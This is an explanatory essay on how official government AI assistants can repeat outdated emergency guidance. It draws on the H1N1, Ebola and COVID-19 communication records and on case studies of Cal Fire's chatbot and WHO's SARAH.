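# How official AI assistants should behave when emergency guidance is uncertain and changing

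## Official assistants and the problem of changing guidance

An official assistant is an AI system that answers questions from the public on behalf of a government or an international body. People type or speak their questions in ordinary language, and the assistant writes a reply, usually with links to the official pages behind it. Most questions are routine. But in an epidemic, a wildfire or a storm, people also ask whether to stay at home, boil the water or leave, and the right answer may differ from what it was two days earlier.

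Guidance is what an authority advises people to do, as distinct from the evidence behind the advice. The guidance in force is the version that the responsible authority currently endorses for a given place and group. Once the authority replaces or withdraws that version, it becomes superseded guidance. When an assistant repeats superseded guidance, the mistake is hard to spot because the answer used to be correct and nothing in its wording looks wrong.

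### What people ask

GOV.UK Chat, in the British government's phone app, answers questions using about 80,000 pages of published guidance. In the seven weeks after its quiet release on 26 March 2026, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, and demand was strongest for answers on tax, driving and transport, and benefits (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The White House launched America.gov in September 2026, promising "an up-to-date answer" to any question (Scribner, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, 2026). The World Health Organization released SARAH, a talking health-information avatar, in 2024.

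*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "citizen queries" for such questions, which individuals ask about the policies, guidance and services that bear on their own circumstances, from welfare and immigration to public health. It also cites a study from 2000 of 27 British advice agencies, whose visitors asked about debt and unemployment but also about HIV/AIDS and, in Belfast, about terrorism and intimidation. People evidently ask about dangers through whatever general advice channel they already use, so an operator should expect an assistant built for tax questions to receive other questions when a river floods. The right answer may also depend on who is asking, since emergency guidance often differs by district, age or state of health.

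### How an assistant produces an answer

Some public chatbots, such as Atlanta's for non-emergency city services, are simple programs that match keywords against a fixed list (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*). GOV.UK Chat and America.gov instead use a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage with plausible words. Four things shape what such an assistant writes, and each can introduce outdated advice.

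**Training data.** A developer trains a model months before the public uses it. The training cutoff is the date when the model's training data ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a typical timetable: training data up to June 2026, release on 1 September 2026, and retirement no sooner than September 2027. If an organisation uses this model for the full year, the training data will be more than a year old by the end, and it will include nothing about an outbreak that began in July 2026.

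A model that lacks a new fact often still has the outdated one. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The European Union had made that figure its limit in February 2024, but they estimate that the model's training data ends around October 2023. The model answered from outdated American standards that allow more lead, without indicating any uncertainty.

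Operators also cannot reliably look up a model's knowledge cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which accuracy fell sharply. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, accuracy fell in September 2023, although OpenAI declared a cutoff of July 2024 and the model's own answer, when asked, was September 2021. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

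Newer models have a subtler fault, which is that they can learn about a change but often fail to apply it unless prompted. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested this with a reform in Vietnam, which cut its 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025. At least 20 of the 67 models tested had learned of the reform, in that they named the right new province at least half the time when the question mentioned it. But when asked simply about an old address, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of cases. Putting a month and year before the question raised that share to as much as 100%. Presumably many years of text with the old names outweigh one year of text with the new ones. Emergency advice that stood for a week would appear in far less text, so the effect may not be the same size. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that retraining a model after guidance changes will be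 enough.

The operator writes instructions, usually called the system prompt, which the software places before every question. They set the assistant's scope and tone and lay down rules, such as answering only from official pages. If the operator includes a helpline number or a sentence about a current outbreak, somebody must remember to update that too.

Instructions also have less effect on a model than they appear to. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) studied Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The service is state-funded but editorially independent, so it is not quite an official assistant, though it works in the same way. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a list of trusted websites and asked it to prefer them, and the share of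 citations to those sites rose from 12% to 21%. An instruction to prefer the newest guidance might work no better.

**Retrieval** means fetching documents or data when a question is asked and giving them to the model to answer from. It is the main defence against an old training cutoff. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how GOV.UK Chat does this. Before any question is asked, the software filters GOV.UK pages by metadata to favour authoritative and recent ones, and splits each page into sections. When somebody asks a question, the software looks for the sections closest in meaning to the question, reorders them with weights that favour more current and relevant content, and passes the best ones to the model.

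The reordering matters because last week's isolation advice and this week's cover the same subject in nearly the same words, so a search by meaning alone can hardly tell them apart. The assistant may also use outdated guidance because a department has left an old page up, or changed a page some hours before the assistant's stored copy is updated. A section can also be separated from the withdrawal notice at the top of its page. GOV.UK Chat keeps each section's parent headings attached, which would help if the notice were in a heading.

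Evrópuvefur's archive is an extreme case of old material, with 742 expert answers written between 2011 and 2013 and not updated since. Even so, reviewers flagged an outdated source in only 16 of the 262 archive-based answers they read. One reason is that about 70% of the system's archive-based answers included a statement that the material was not sufficient. This is only partly reassuring, because the gap was visible in part due to the many questions about events the archive had never covered. After guidance changes, an archive usually holds an older answer to the exact question being asked, so there is no gap to notice.

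Searching the open web instead brings in newer pages, but the Icelandic reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web-based answers they read. Their form did not let them mark web pages as outdated, so the study did not measure how often that problem occurred.

Earlier messages in a conversation can also give an assistant outdated information. GOV.UK Chat uses a person's earlier messages to interpret new ones, and *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) advises users to clear their chats before starting a new topic because the answers will be more accurate. Someone who asks about a flood on Monday and returns to the same chat on Thursday may be giving the model Monday's information again.

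**Generated text.** The model then writes its reply from all of this together, and may fill gaps in the retrieved pages with material from its training. GOV.UK Chat has one automatic check that blocks unsuitable questions and another that validates the reply. Checks like these are better at catching invented claims than outdated ones. The Government Digital Service judges the assistant partly on whether an answer strictly follows the retrieved content and whether its facts match GOV.UK sources. An accurate summary of a superseded page that is still on GOV.UK would meet both criteria.

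Models also tend to answer when they should decline. Majithia and colleagues tested 11 models on questions drawn from a set of about 22,000 based on GOV.UK, and found that they rarely declined to answer and gave long responses. But when there is little guidance, the Government Digital Service would rather its own assistant give a partial answer, with its limits stated, or no answer, than a misleading one.

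### Situation, evidence and guidance

In an emergency, three things go out of date at different speeds. The situation is what is happening, such as where the fire is or how many people are ill. The evidence is what measurements and studies show about the situation. The guidance is what the authority advises as a result.

An emergency, the evidence about it and the official guidance can change at different times. A fire can cross a road in minutes, but the crew's report takes longer to reach the control room, and the evacuation order changes only when an official issues a new one. In an epidemic, the number of infections changes daily, but a study of how long patients stay infectious takes weeks. The authority may then revise its isolation advice overnight or leave it unchanged for months. Authorities may also change guidance without new evidence because tests or hospital beds have run short,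 or keep it despite new evidence because the responsible committee has not met or finds the studies too weak.

Even a final decision may not take effect immediately. Vietnam's parliament approved the new provinces on 12 June 2025, and they began operating on 1 July. An assistant that found the resolution on 20 June and began giving out the new addresses would have been eleven days early.

The claim "this answer is up to date" is too broad, because parts of the same answer can differ in age. An assistant connected to a live feed of case numbers can give this morning's count alongside last month's advice, and the current number will make the outdated advice look current too.

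Uncertainty should likewise be separated into two kinds. Direct uncertainty is about a fact or number itself. If a health agency estimates that a new infection sends between 1% and 4% of patients to hospital, the range expresses direct uncertainty. Indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the evidence behind a claim. If the agency's estimate rests on two weeks of records from a single hospital, that is a reason for indirect uncertainty, even if the range is much narrower. People can easily mistake a precise figure based on poor data for a reliable one, and an assistant makes this mistake more likely when it gives the figure without saying where it came from.

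Both kinds of uncertainty concern the hazard, and neither makes the guidance itself unclear. An authority can be unsure how a disease spreads and still clearly tell people to stay at home for now. Conversely, an assistant may be unable to tell which of two pages of guidance is in force even when the science is settled. The assistant should word this doubt about records differently from a doubt about the disease.

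### Why an official error is different

Any chatbot can give outdated advice, and Majithia and colleagues point out that the harm to the person who trusted it may be severe and invisible. An official assistant's advice also carries the authority's name. Einarsson and colleagues argue that people's trust in public information depends on their trust in the institution behind it, and that doubts about the information can damage trust in the institution. Such damage would be serious in an emergency, because the institution will need people to believe its next warning.

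There is some evidence the other way. The people whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed in Atlanta blamed the city chatbot's clumsiness on the technology, not on how the government was run. But there were only 16 of them, most were already interested in civic affairs, and the chatbot's typical mistake was to misunderstand a report about a pavement or a missed rubbish collection. People might be less patient with wrong advice about evacuation.

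Scale is a less straightforward difference. Commercial chatbots have far more users than any official assistant. According to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026), the GOV.UK app had 563,000 registered users in May 2026, and they have to opt in to the chat. An official assistant is better compared with the phone line it relieves. Advisers on a phone line make different mistakes, and one may correct another. An assistant that draws on one outdated page can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, and in an emergency those people are likely to be in the same danger at the same time. Correcting the page can fix every later answer, but it does not help people who have already read the wrong one.

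Official assistants may matter most to people who do not read English. Cal Fire, California's fire agency, offers its chatbot in 70 languages, according to the California Governor's Office's *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025). For some residents, it may be the only official channel they can read. These residents would also struggle to catch an error, because the usual safeguard is a link to the source page, which is of little use to them if the page is in English. The answers they receive may also be worse. Einarsson and colleagues note that models still do better on a task in English than on the same task in Icelandic, a language with about 370,000 speakers.

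### The work this leaves

An authority that means to keep an assistant running through an emergency has to do the following, roughly in this order:

1. keep a record of which guidance is in force, for which place and group;
2. make the model answer from that record, and admit what it cannot see;
3. tell people what is known, what is not known and what to do in the meantime;
4. tell them when the guidance has changed, including those who acted on the earlier version;
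5. answer when official sources disagree, or when others dispute them;
6. arrange the handover, which means passing a user from the assistant to a person or an emergency service;
7. test the assistant, correct its errors and answer for them.

Steering a language model is new, but much of the work of communicating uncertain and changing guidance is older than chatbots. Health authorities did it, sometimes well and sometimes badly, during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, the West African Ebola epidemic and COVID-19.

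## What H1N1, Ebola and COVID-19 showed about official advice under uncertainty

The three emergencies differed greatly in severity, but in each one authorities had to advise the public before they understood the disease, and later had to revise some of that advice. Official reviews document fairly thoroughly what officials advised and when, but they give much weaker evidence of how the changes affected trust, because people were also reacting to the disease, shortages and politicians.

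### H1N1 influenza, 2009

Laboratories identified a new influenza virus, H1N1, in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. Early figures were alarming. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died, according to *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), a review of WHO's response by a committee of outside experts that WHO convened. The committee judged that severity remained very uncertain through the middle of the year.

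During the H1N1 outbreak, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or CDC (2009), updated its advice to schools in a health alert of 1 May. It told communities with a confirmed case to consider closing schools for up to 14 days, depending on how severe and widespread the illness was. By Monday 4 May, some 330,000 children were out of school. The agency's acting head told reporters that it was rethinking the advice (Associated Press, *Students Get 'Flu Days' Even as CDC Reconsiders*, 2009). On 5 May, CDC withdrew it and asked only that pupils and staff with symptoms stay at home.

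CDC stopped advising schools to close because of new evidence. By 4 May, CDC (2009) had counted more than 1,000 confirmed or probable cases in 44 states, so the virus was already too widespread for closing single schools to achieve much, and most cases were no worse than seasonal influenza. HealthDay's *Stay Home With H1N1, but Don't Race to Shut Schools* reported that the agency also defended its earlier advice as sensible when the virus was unknown. CDC was careful not to promise that the virus was mild, writing only that the available data did not indicate an unusually severe one. In August it again advised against closures, while leaving the decision to local officials (CIDRAP's *CDC advises against closing schools during H1N1 outbreaks* (2009)).

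Any damage the reversal did to trust was not both large and lasting. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a national survey from March and April 2010 in which 89% of adults said they would trust CDC a great deal or somewhat for information about protecting themselves from H1N1. But the survey took place almost a year after the reversal, following a pandemic that most people had found mild, and the question was not about schools.

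The vaccine forecasts did more visible damage. During the summer, the US health department told states and the public to expect 120 to 160 million doses in October. Distributors shipped fewer than 17 million that month. In early November, 54% of adults told Gallup that the government was doing a poor or very poor job of supplying the vaccine. It became widely available only in late December, when weekly cases were already more than 90% below their peak. GAO concluded that the shortfall had diminished the credibility of every level of government.

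The department's published range did not help, because the true figure fell far below its lower end. A senior CDC official admitted to GAO that the agency had not adequately conveyed how uncertain the estimates were. The estimates improved in November, after the department placed staff in the vaccine factories and made manufacturers report their schedules in a standard form. The published range had covered some of the direct uncertainty but none of the indirect uncertainty, which lay in the quality of the manufacturers' reports.

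About half of American adults were willing to be vaccinated against H1N1 at the start, but only about 23% got the vaccine. Health officials in Fulton County, Georgia, said the parents they dealt with lost interest because the outbreak had already peaked, which is a simpler explanation than lost trust. The 2010 survey also suggests that people can be angry at an agency about a missed vaccine delivery and still believe its advice on washing their hands.

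Officials also passed on superseded guidance during the H1N1 pandemic. CDC at first wanted a laboratory to confirm each case, but at the end of August 2009 it began to accept diagnoses based on symptoms. Emergency managers in Georgia told GAO that one federal department was still giving states the old rule while another gave them the new one.

In June 2009 WHO declared an H1N1 pandemic, which is Phase 6, the top of its alert scale. Critics later accused it of secretly changing the definition of a pandemic so that it could make the declaration and trigger vaccine contracts. Officially, a pandemic depends on how far a disease spreads, not on how many people it kills. But one WHO web page, written with a deadly bird flu in mind, had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO reworded the page on 4 May that year without telling readers.

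The review committee found no evidence of commercial influence, and concluded that WHO had delayed the declaration until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. It still held WHO partly responsible for the suspicion, because WHO had made the edit without notice, kept the names of its emergency advisers confidential until August 2010, and taken almost five months to answer the charge about the drug industry. The committee relied on testimony and documents, so its findings do not show how many members of the public heard of the affair. The new wording was more accurate than the old, but WHO lost credibility because it did not announce the correction.

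### Ebola, 2014 to 2018

#### "No cure" in West Africa

When Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014, early posters and broadcasts warned that the disease was deadly and had no vaccine, treatment or cure. This was true in the narrow sense that no drug had been approved, but patients who received fluids and nursing were more likely to survive, and those in a treatment unit did not infect their families. WHO's account, *One year into the Ebola epidemic* (2015), concluded that the messages had the opposite of their intended effect. Families who heard that doctors could do nothing decided to nurse their relatives at home.

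Interviews in Liberia are consistent with this, though they also show other fears. *Contextualizing Risk Perception and Trust in the Community-Based Response to Ebola* quotes people describing a belief that anyone the ambulance took to a treatment unit would die there, and that staff put chlorine in the food. A respondent from Lofa County recalled that neighbours would listen to someone they knew who had been in a unit and survived. The interviews cannot separate the effect of the posters from that of the many real deaths in the units, or from a distrust of government that predated the epidemic. The mechanism is still plausible even if nobody said anything false, because the message described the danger and left out the reason to seek care.

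#### Dallas

On 30 September 2014, CDC announced the first Ebola case diagnosed in the United States, in a man who had flown from Liberia and was in a Dallas hospital (CDC, 2014). CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, said he had no doubt that the agency would control the case so that the disease did "not spread widely in this country" (Democracy Now!, *CDC Says First US Ebola Case Can Be Contained*, 2014). His blunter statement, "we will stop it here", became the headline of Lupkin's *First Ebola Case in US* (2014). Five days later he told ABC that the country would stop the virus "in its tracks" (Bouchard, *CDC Head Frieden on Ebola in America*, 2014).

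The patient died on 8 October, and two of the nurses who had cared for him caught the virus. There was no wide outbreak, so Frieden's careful claim came true. But early CDC statements had also indicated, wrongly, that any "advanced hospital", meaning one with an intensive care unit, could safely treat an Ebola patient. After Dallas, many Americans doubted whether hospitals were ready, according to the *Report of the Independent Panel* (2016), which reviewed how the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) responded to Ebola.

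The panel also explained how the messages had become too reassuring. Several parts of government cleared them before release, often editing them for brevity and clarity. This took so long that the text could not keep up with events. A sentence that was reasonable when drafted could be overconfident by the time it was released, even if nobody intended to give false comfort.

On 20 October, CDC issued stricter rules on protective equipment in *Tightened Guidance for U.S. Healthcare Workers on Personal Protective Equipment for Ebola* (2014). The notice usefully compares the new list with that of 1 August. CDC added coveralls and disposable hoods, dropped goggles because they might leave skin exposed and could fog, and required a trained monitor to watch each worker dress and undress. CDC was less open about the reason for the change. It said it was tightening the guidance "to ensure there is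 no ambiguity" and credited the experience of three hospitals where no worker had fallen ill, but did not mention Dallas. The Independent Panel on the HHS Ebola Response read the revision as a tacit admission that the original rules had not given enough protection, and concluded that this undermined CDC's credibility.

That conclusion concerns CDC's "stakeholders", and the panel interviewed more than 200 people involved in the response, so it is better evidence about health workers and officials than about the public. *PPE changes, confusion preceded Dallas nurses' Ebola infections* (2015) describes a separate expert investigation of the Dallas hospital, which found that staff had "lost confidence" as the equipment rules kept changing during the patient's treatment. The changes also did more immediate harm, because staff had to work out which rules to follow while caring for an infectious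 patient. Frieden defended the original guidelines by saying that outside experts had approved them and that they agreed with WHO's, as AMA's *CDC issues new Ebola guidelines to protect health professionals* reported, but the rules had still been insufficient.

CIDRAP's *When the next shoe drops*, a commentary on these events, concludes that officials should err on the alarming side because over-reassurance erodes trust far more than alarmism does. The Dallas record fits this. But the commentary offers no measurements, and the H1N1 dispute shows that a warning that sounds too grave also does harm. In 2014, for example, critics accused CDC of hype over a worst-case model that projected up to 1.4 million West African Ebola cases by January 2015. The epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases. Given this evidence, an assistant should not adopt a standing bias towards alarm.

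#### Eastern Congo

In September 2018, a month after an Ebola outbreak was declared in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Vinck, Pham and colleagues interviewed 961 randomly chosen adults in the cities of Beni and Butembo (*Institutional trust and misinformation in the response to the 2018–19 Ebola outbreak*, 2019). They found that 32% trusted local authorities to represent their interests, and a quarter believed the outbreak was not real. People who had low trust or believed false claims about the outbreak were less likely to say they would accept a vaccine or seek formal care.

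The strength of these links is less certain than it appears from the published numbers. For vaccine acceptance, Vinck and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.22), which means the odds of accepting were about a fifth as high in one group as in the other. A sample of 961 people cannot give an estimate that precise. Presumably the software treated each respondent's survey weight as a count of people, which would make the sample look hundreds of times larger than it was.

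Oppenheim, Lidow and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge and beliefs about Ebola virus in a conflict-affected area*, surveyed 658 people across the province by text message at almost the same time and found much higher trust in health workers, 83% against 61.5% in the interviews. They suggest as reasons that their sample covered a wider area and was probably richer and better educated. Neither difference explains the whole gap. They also report that trust in the region is generally higher in cities, where Vinck and colleagues worked, and even among interviewees who had finished secondary school, only 67% trusted health workers. People may also answer a text message differently from a stranger at the door. An operator should be wary of relying on any single poll to judge whether the public trusts its advice.

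*On the coloniality of global public health* objects that journalists, officials and WHO used the survey to blame patients' false beliefs for the spread of the disease. Vinck and colleagues questioned everyone once, at the same time, so the survey cannot support that claim. Distrust may lead people to refuse a vaccine, but years of armed violence could produce both the distrust and the refusal. The same caution applies to a Liberian study, *Are socio-demographic and economic characteristics good predictors of misinformation during an epidemic?*, which found that trust in government was the strongest predictor of who was misinformed.

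### COVID-19, 2020 and 2021

In February 2020, the CDC did not advise healthy Americans to wear masks. The US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, went further in a post on 29 February, telling people to stop buying masks because they did not protect the general public. He added that communities would be at risk if health workers could not get them. Readers could reasonably wonder why masks would protect health workers but not the public. Possible reasons included training, fit and hours spent close to patients, but Adams did not give them in the post.

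On 3 April CDC reversed its position and recommended cloth face coverings in shops and other places where people could not keep apart. It cited recent studies showing that people without symptoms could pass on the virus, and asked the public to leave surgical masks and respirators to health workers. WHO made a similar change on 5 June. The evidence justified the new advice, but a mask shortage had helped shape the old advice, and officials had presented part of a rationing decision as a fact about masks.

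The reversal did not stop people from covering their faces. Fisher, Barile and colleagues surveyed about 500 American adults online within days of the change and about 500 more a month later (*Factors Associated with Cloth Face Covering Use Among Adults During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 2020). Among those who had left home in the previous week, the share who had worn a face covering rose from 62% to 76%. Local mandates, rising deaths and better supplies also encouraged people to wear them, so a loss of trust could have slowed the rise without showing in these figures.

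WHO took much longer to correct its account of how the virus spreads. On 28 March 2020 it posted, under the label "FACT", that COVID-19 was not airborne. It meant that people caught the virus mainly from larger droplets that soon fall to the ground, not from aerosols, the fine particles that hang in the air. This matters because distance and handwashing help against droplets, while aerosols call for ventilation and better masks. WHO had little evidence for or against airborne spread at the time, but the post presented the question as settled.

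In July 2020, 239 scientists backed *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*, an appeal by Morawska and Milton. Within days WHO accepted that it could not rule out aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. Its public question-and-answer page described such spread plainly from 30 April 2021 and used the word "airborne" from 23 December 2021, almost 21 months after the original post. WHO made both changes by editing the page, without a comparable announcement, so people who had believed the 2020 post had no particular reason to check again.

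American mask advice changed twice more in 2021. On 13 May CDC announced that fully vaccinated people could go without masks in most indoor places. On 27 July it asked them to wear masks indoors again in areas where transmission was substantial or high. The Delta variant had spread in between, and 346 of the 469 cases in an outbreak in Barnstable County, Massachusetts, were in fully vaccinated people. CDC did not publish those figures until three days later, on 30 July, so people outside the agency could not check the main new evidence when the advice changed. The July advice also depended on local case counts, so the right answer could differ between neighbouring counties and change from week to week.

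CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, had said in May that the agency might have to change the recommendation if things got worse. This is forewarning, which means telling people in advance that guidance is likely to change, and why. But a warning given once at a press briefing does not reach somebody who hears weeks later only that masks are no longer necessary, so anyone who repeats the advice has to repeat the warning too.

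In *Trust In US Federal, State, And Local Public Health Agencies During COVID-19*, SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues (2023) asked 4,208 American adults in February 2022 why they did or did not trust public health agencies. Those with less trust mostly pointed to political influence and inconsistent recommendations. This is the most direct evidence that reversals harmed trust, but people are not always right about why they distrust an institution, and someone who already disliked an agency for political reasons would readily cite its changes in advice.

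### What caused the changes, and what they did to trust

It would be wrong to count all of these as science correcting itself.

| Change | Time between old and new version | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| US school-closure advice withdrawn, 2009 | 4 days | New evidence on spread and severity |
| US vaccine forecast missed, 2009 | About 3 months | Overconfidence in production estimates |
| US Ebola equipment rules tightened, 2014 | 80 days | Infections that exposed overconfident advice |
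| US mask advice reversed, 2020 | About 5 weeks | New evidence, and a shortage behind the old advice |
| WHO's account of airborne spread corrected, 2020–21 | Almost 21 months | Overconfidence, then slow acceptance of evidence |
| US masks for vaccinated people restored, 2021 | 75 days | New variant and new evidence |

At least in the Ebola record, politics affected what governments did more than it affected what agencies advised. New York, New Jersey and Maine imposed stricter quarantine rules than the CDC recommended. The Independent Panel on the HHS Ebola Response credited airport screening with finding people who might have been exposed and with easing intense political pressure for travel bans. An honest explanation of such a measure would mention both purposes.

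The same agency changed its advice in both 2009 and 2014. In 2009 it did so within days, gave its reasons, and had an explicit goal of preparing the public for changing recommendations. In 2014, the panel noted, HHS did not always emphasise what was unknown, though it had during H1N1. People may well forgive a change in advice and resent misplaced certainty, but H1N1 was also mild for most people, and no nurse fell ill because of the school advice, so these two episodes cannot show how much each difference mattered.

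More surveys of the same kind would not settle the question. When a national agency changes its advice, the whole country hears within a day or two, so there is no comparable group that missed the news. Differences between polls taken before and after the change would also reflect the new variant, the new death toll and the president's statements that week. Experiments can isolate the effect of wording by showing different versions to randomly chosen groups, but participants don't face the fear and stakes of a real emergency.

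The records are more reliable on how misleading messages came about. For somebody designing an assistant, that is the more useful part.

### What an assistant could do differently

Many of the problems described above came from the wording of official advice, which an assistant repeats thousands of times. An assistant cannot produce vaccine, and it will not persuade someone who thinks the outbreak is made up.

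An official assistant should keep a claim's limits when it repeats the claim. A program that shortens text can treat "will not spread widely" and "we will stop it here" as nearly equivalent, but only the first was still true two weeks later. Forecasts need even more care than advice. An assistant asked in September 2009 when the H1N1 vaccine would arrive should have given the forecast with its date and source, explained that it depended on factory output nobody had yet seen, and advised checking again before making plans.

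Operators need to be able to withdraw reassuring statements quickly. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, old guidance stayed in use while its replacement waited for clearance. WHO had a similar bottleneck in 2009, when a single official had to approve every guidance document. An operator can avoid part of this delay by letting a duty officer withdraw a statement before a replacement is approved. For an hour or a day, the assistant would then tell people that the authority is reviewing its advice on that point, as CDC's acting head told reporters on 4 May 2009. A parent deciding whether to arrange two weeks of childcare would have wanted to know that the advice was under review.

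When guidance changes, the assistant should give the authority's actual reason, even if it is unflattering. If masks are scarce and nurses need them first, people can understand that, and many will cooperate. The assistant must not say instead that masks do not work. If the authority has published no reason, the assistant should not supply one from the model's general knowledge, because a language model is likely to invent a plausible scientific reason. The assistant should also never change an answer without saying so, even to make it more accurate. The committee that reviewed WHO recommended tracking and archiving changes to web pages, and the same should be done for changes to an assistant's standard answers.

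Warnings should include the information that makes them worth acting on. In 2014, answering "is there a cure for Ebola?" with only "no" was accurate but could have led to deaths. It would have been better to add that early care improved the chance of survival and protected the family, and to tell people where to find it.

Translations have to change at the same time as the English text. Vermont needed H1N1 materials in seven languages, and CDC had covered only two. Producing the rest took several weeks, and state officials told GAO that the delay had affected vaccination among speakers of those languages. An assistant can avoid such delays by translating in seconds, provided that it works from the current guidance and doesn't reuse a stored translation of an old version.

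Many people will get the assistant's answer secondhand. The Communication Initiative's *Institutional Trust and Misinformation in the Response to the 2018-19 Ebola Outbreak* reports that 89% of the people interviewed in Beni and Butembo had heard about Ebola from friends and family, and 29% from the national government. Somebody who gets a useful answer will copy it into a family chat, where it may circulate for weeks. The sentence that gives the advice should therefore include the date and the place it applies to, because a separate banner would not be copied with it.

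## Keeping a record of which guidance is in force

An assistant can repeat official advice accurately only if its operator knows which version is in force. That information is often scattered across web pages, press releases and local alert systems, each maintained by a different office. Two official assistants, one in California and one at the World Health Organization, launched with this problem unsolved.

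### Cal Fire's chatbot

When Cal Fire launched Ask CAL FIRE in May 2025, the California Governor's Office promised "near-real-time emergency information". The chatbot, built by the South Carolina company Citibot, draws its answers from the agency's main website and its fire preparedness site. The news organisation CalMatters tested it over the following weeks.

CalMatters asked the chatbot whether the Ranch Fire, which had burned 4,293 acres in San Bernardino County, was contained. The chatbot replied that the fire was 50% contained according to the "latest" update, dated 10 June. That update was six days old, and the fire was by then 85% contained. The error probably did little harm because the old figure was more worrying than the true one. If the fire had crossed its containment lines in those six days, the same error would have made it look safer than it was. The chatbot gave the date,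 so a careful reader could have noticed that the update was old, but the word "latest" implied that there was no newer update.

The cause is unclear. The chatbot's copy of the website may have been six days old. The chatbot may also have picked the wrong page, because Cal Fire can leave several dated reports on the same fire online. For example, Cal Fire's *Ag Fire Status Update Reports* (2026) lists five reports on one fire.

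The chatbot's answers also depended on how a question was worded. "What should I have in my evacuation kit?" produced a list of supplies. When the question used "go bag", "wildfire ready kit" or "fire preparedness kit" instead, the chatbot gave only a link to the preparedness site, sometimes saying it was not sure. "Go bag" is common enough that Cal OES, California's emergency office, uses it in *Evacuation Warning vs. Evacuation Order*. The advice was on the site, but the software failed to match it to the question.

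The chatbot's most serious gap was that it could not report evacuation orders. When asked who issues them, it sometimes correctly named law enforcement and sometimes said it did not know. Issac Sanchez, Cal Fire's deputy chief of communications, agreed that people could reasonably expect it to answer questions about evacuations. He said that for a fire without any orders, it should answer that "there doesn't appear to be any evacuations associated with this incident". That answer is safe only if the assistant receives every order, because an assistant without evacuation data would give the same answer for a fire where sheriff's deputies were already telling residents to leave.

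The think tank commentary *Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk*, from R Street, argues that ordinary data feeds would have fixed these problems more cheaply than AI. That seems right for containment figures. The commentary also proposes vetted answers to common questions, but a system would still have to match the right answer to someone who types "go bag". Evacuation orders are harder than the commentary suggests. According to the local news organisation LAist, Southern California has no central alert system for them and each county runs its own, so somebody would have to build and maintain a connection to every county. Part of that work may already be done, because in September 2026 the map on CAL FIRE's home page had a layer for evacuation orders and warnings.

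The chatbot is still in service, and procurement records show that Cal Fire plans to host it until at least 2027. Cal Fire said it was improving the answers by reviewing the questions people ask. In an Instagram post copied by the website Gondola, the agency recommends the chatbot for information on active fires but tells people to follow their county sheriff and local emergency office for evacuation orders.

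California has also begun piloting a more general assistant, AskCA, which covers disaster recovery among other subjects. Governor Newsom's office promises answers backed by "verified sources" (*Government, made easier. Governor Newsom introduces AskCA, a new AI-powered tool*, 2026). The Office of Data and Innovation warns that an answer may be "out of date" and tells users to check important information with the agency concerned (*Conditions of use*, 2026). The warning is fair for a prototype, but it means that people who may have just lost their homes have to check the answers themselves.

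### WHO's SARAH

WHO opened SARAH to the public on 2 April 2024. It used an animated face to talk with people in eight languages about subjects such as smoking, stress and healthy eating. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, so the model's built-in information was two and a half years old at launch.

*WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information* (Nix, 2024) reports that SARAH, the WHO chatbot, was asked whether American regulators had approved lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. SARAH answered that the drug was still in clinical trials, but the regulators had approved it in January 2023. WHO had programmed SARAH not to discuss specific drugs, so the instruction had failed and the model had answered from outdated training data.

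The other question was whether deaths from hepatitis were increasing. In this case SARAH could access WHO's recent report, but it gave no details from it until the user told it to check the WHO website for newer figures. WHO said it was checking whether updates reached SARAH late. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 685*, which summarises a report by Politico, adds that SARAH reportedly gave contradictory answers to the same question.

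Most of SARAH's subjects change slowly, and 2021 advice on quitting smoking is still mostly sound. But WHO was also asking researchers and governments how it might use the assistant in health emergencies, and a model from 2021 would have had no information about a disease that emerged later.

WHO's *S.A.R.A.H* now describes the assistant in the past tense, as a research prototype that is "not currently in active public deployment". It gives neither a date nor a reason for the withdrawal. Hunter (2026), in *Soul Machines in receivership*, reported that Soul Machines, the New Zealand company that built the avatar, went into receivership on 5 February 2026, but WHO does not connect the two events. A WHO list of permitted uses of AI, posted by Pujari (2026), still allows assistants like SARAH to provide health information, but not medical advice without proper verification by health professionals.

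### What the record contains

A guidance record is a database with one entry for each piece of advice. The assistant answers from the entries in force and the pages linked to them.

The operator first has to decide whose advice counts. Each topic in each place needs one responsible authority, and a single emergency can involve several. In a Californian wildfire, Cal Fire reports how much of the fire is contained, while law enforcement orders evacuations. When federal departments gave Georgia conflicting H1N1 rules in 2009, a record that accepted the case definition only from CDC would have excluded the old definition. The entry for each authority should also name a post that somebody currently holds and a telephone number that works at night, because a department's web pages can stay online after a reorganisation has abolished it.

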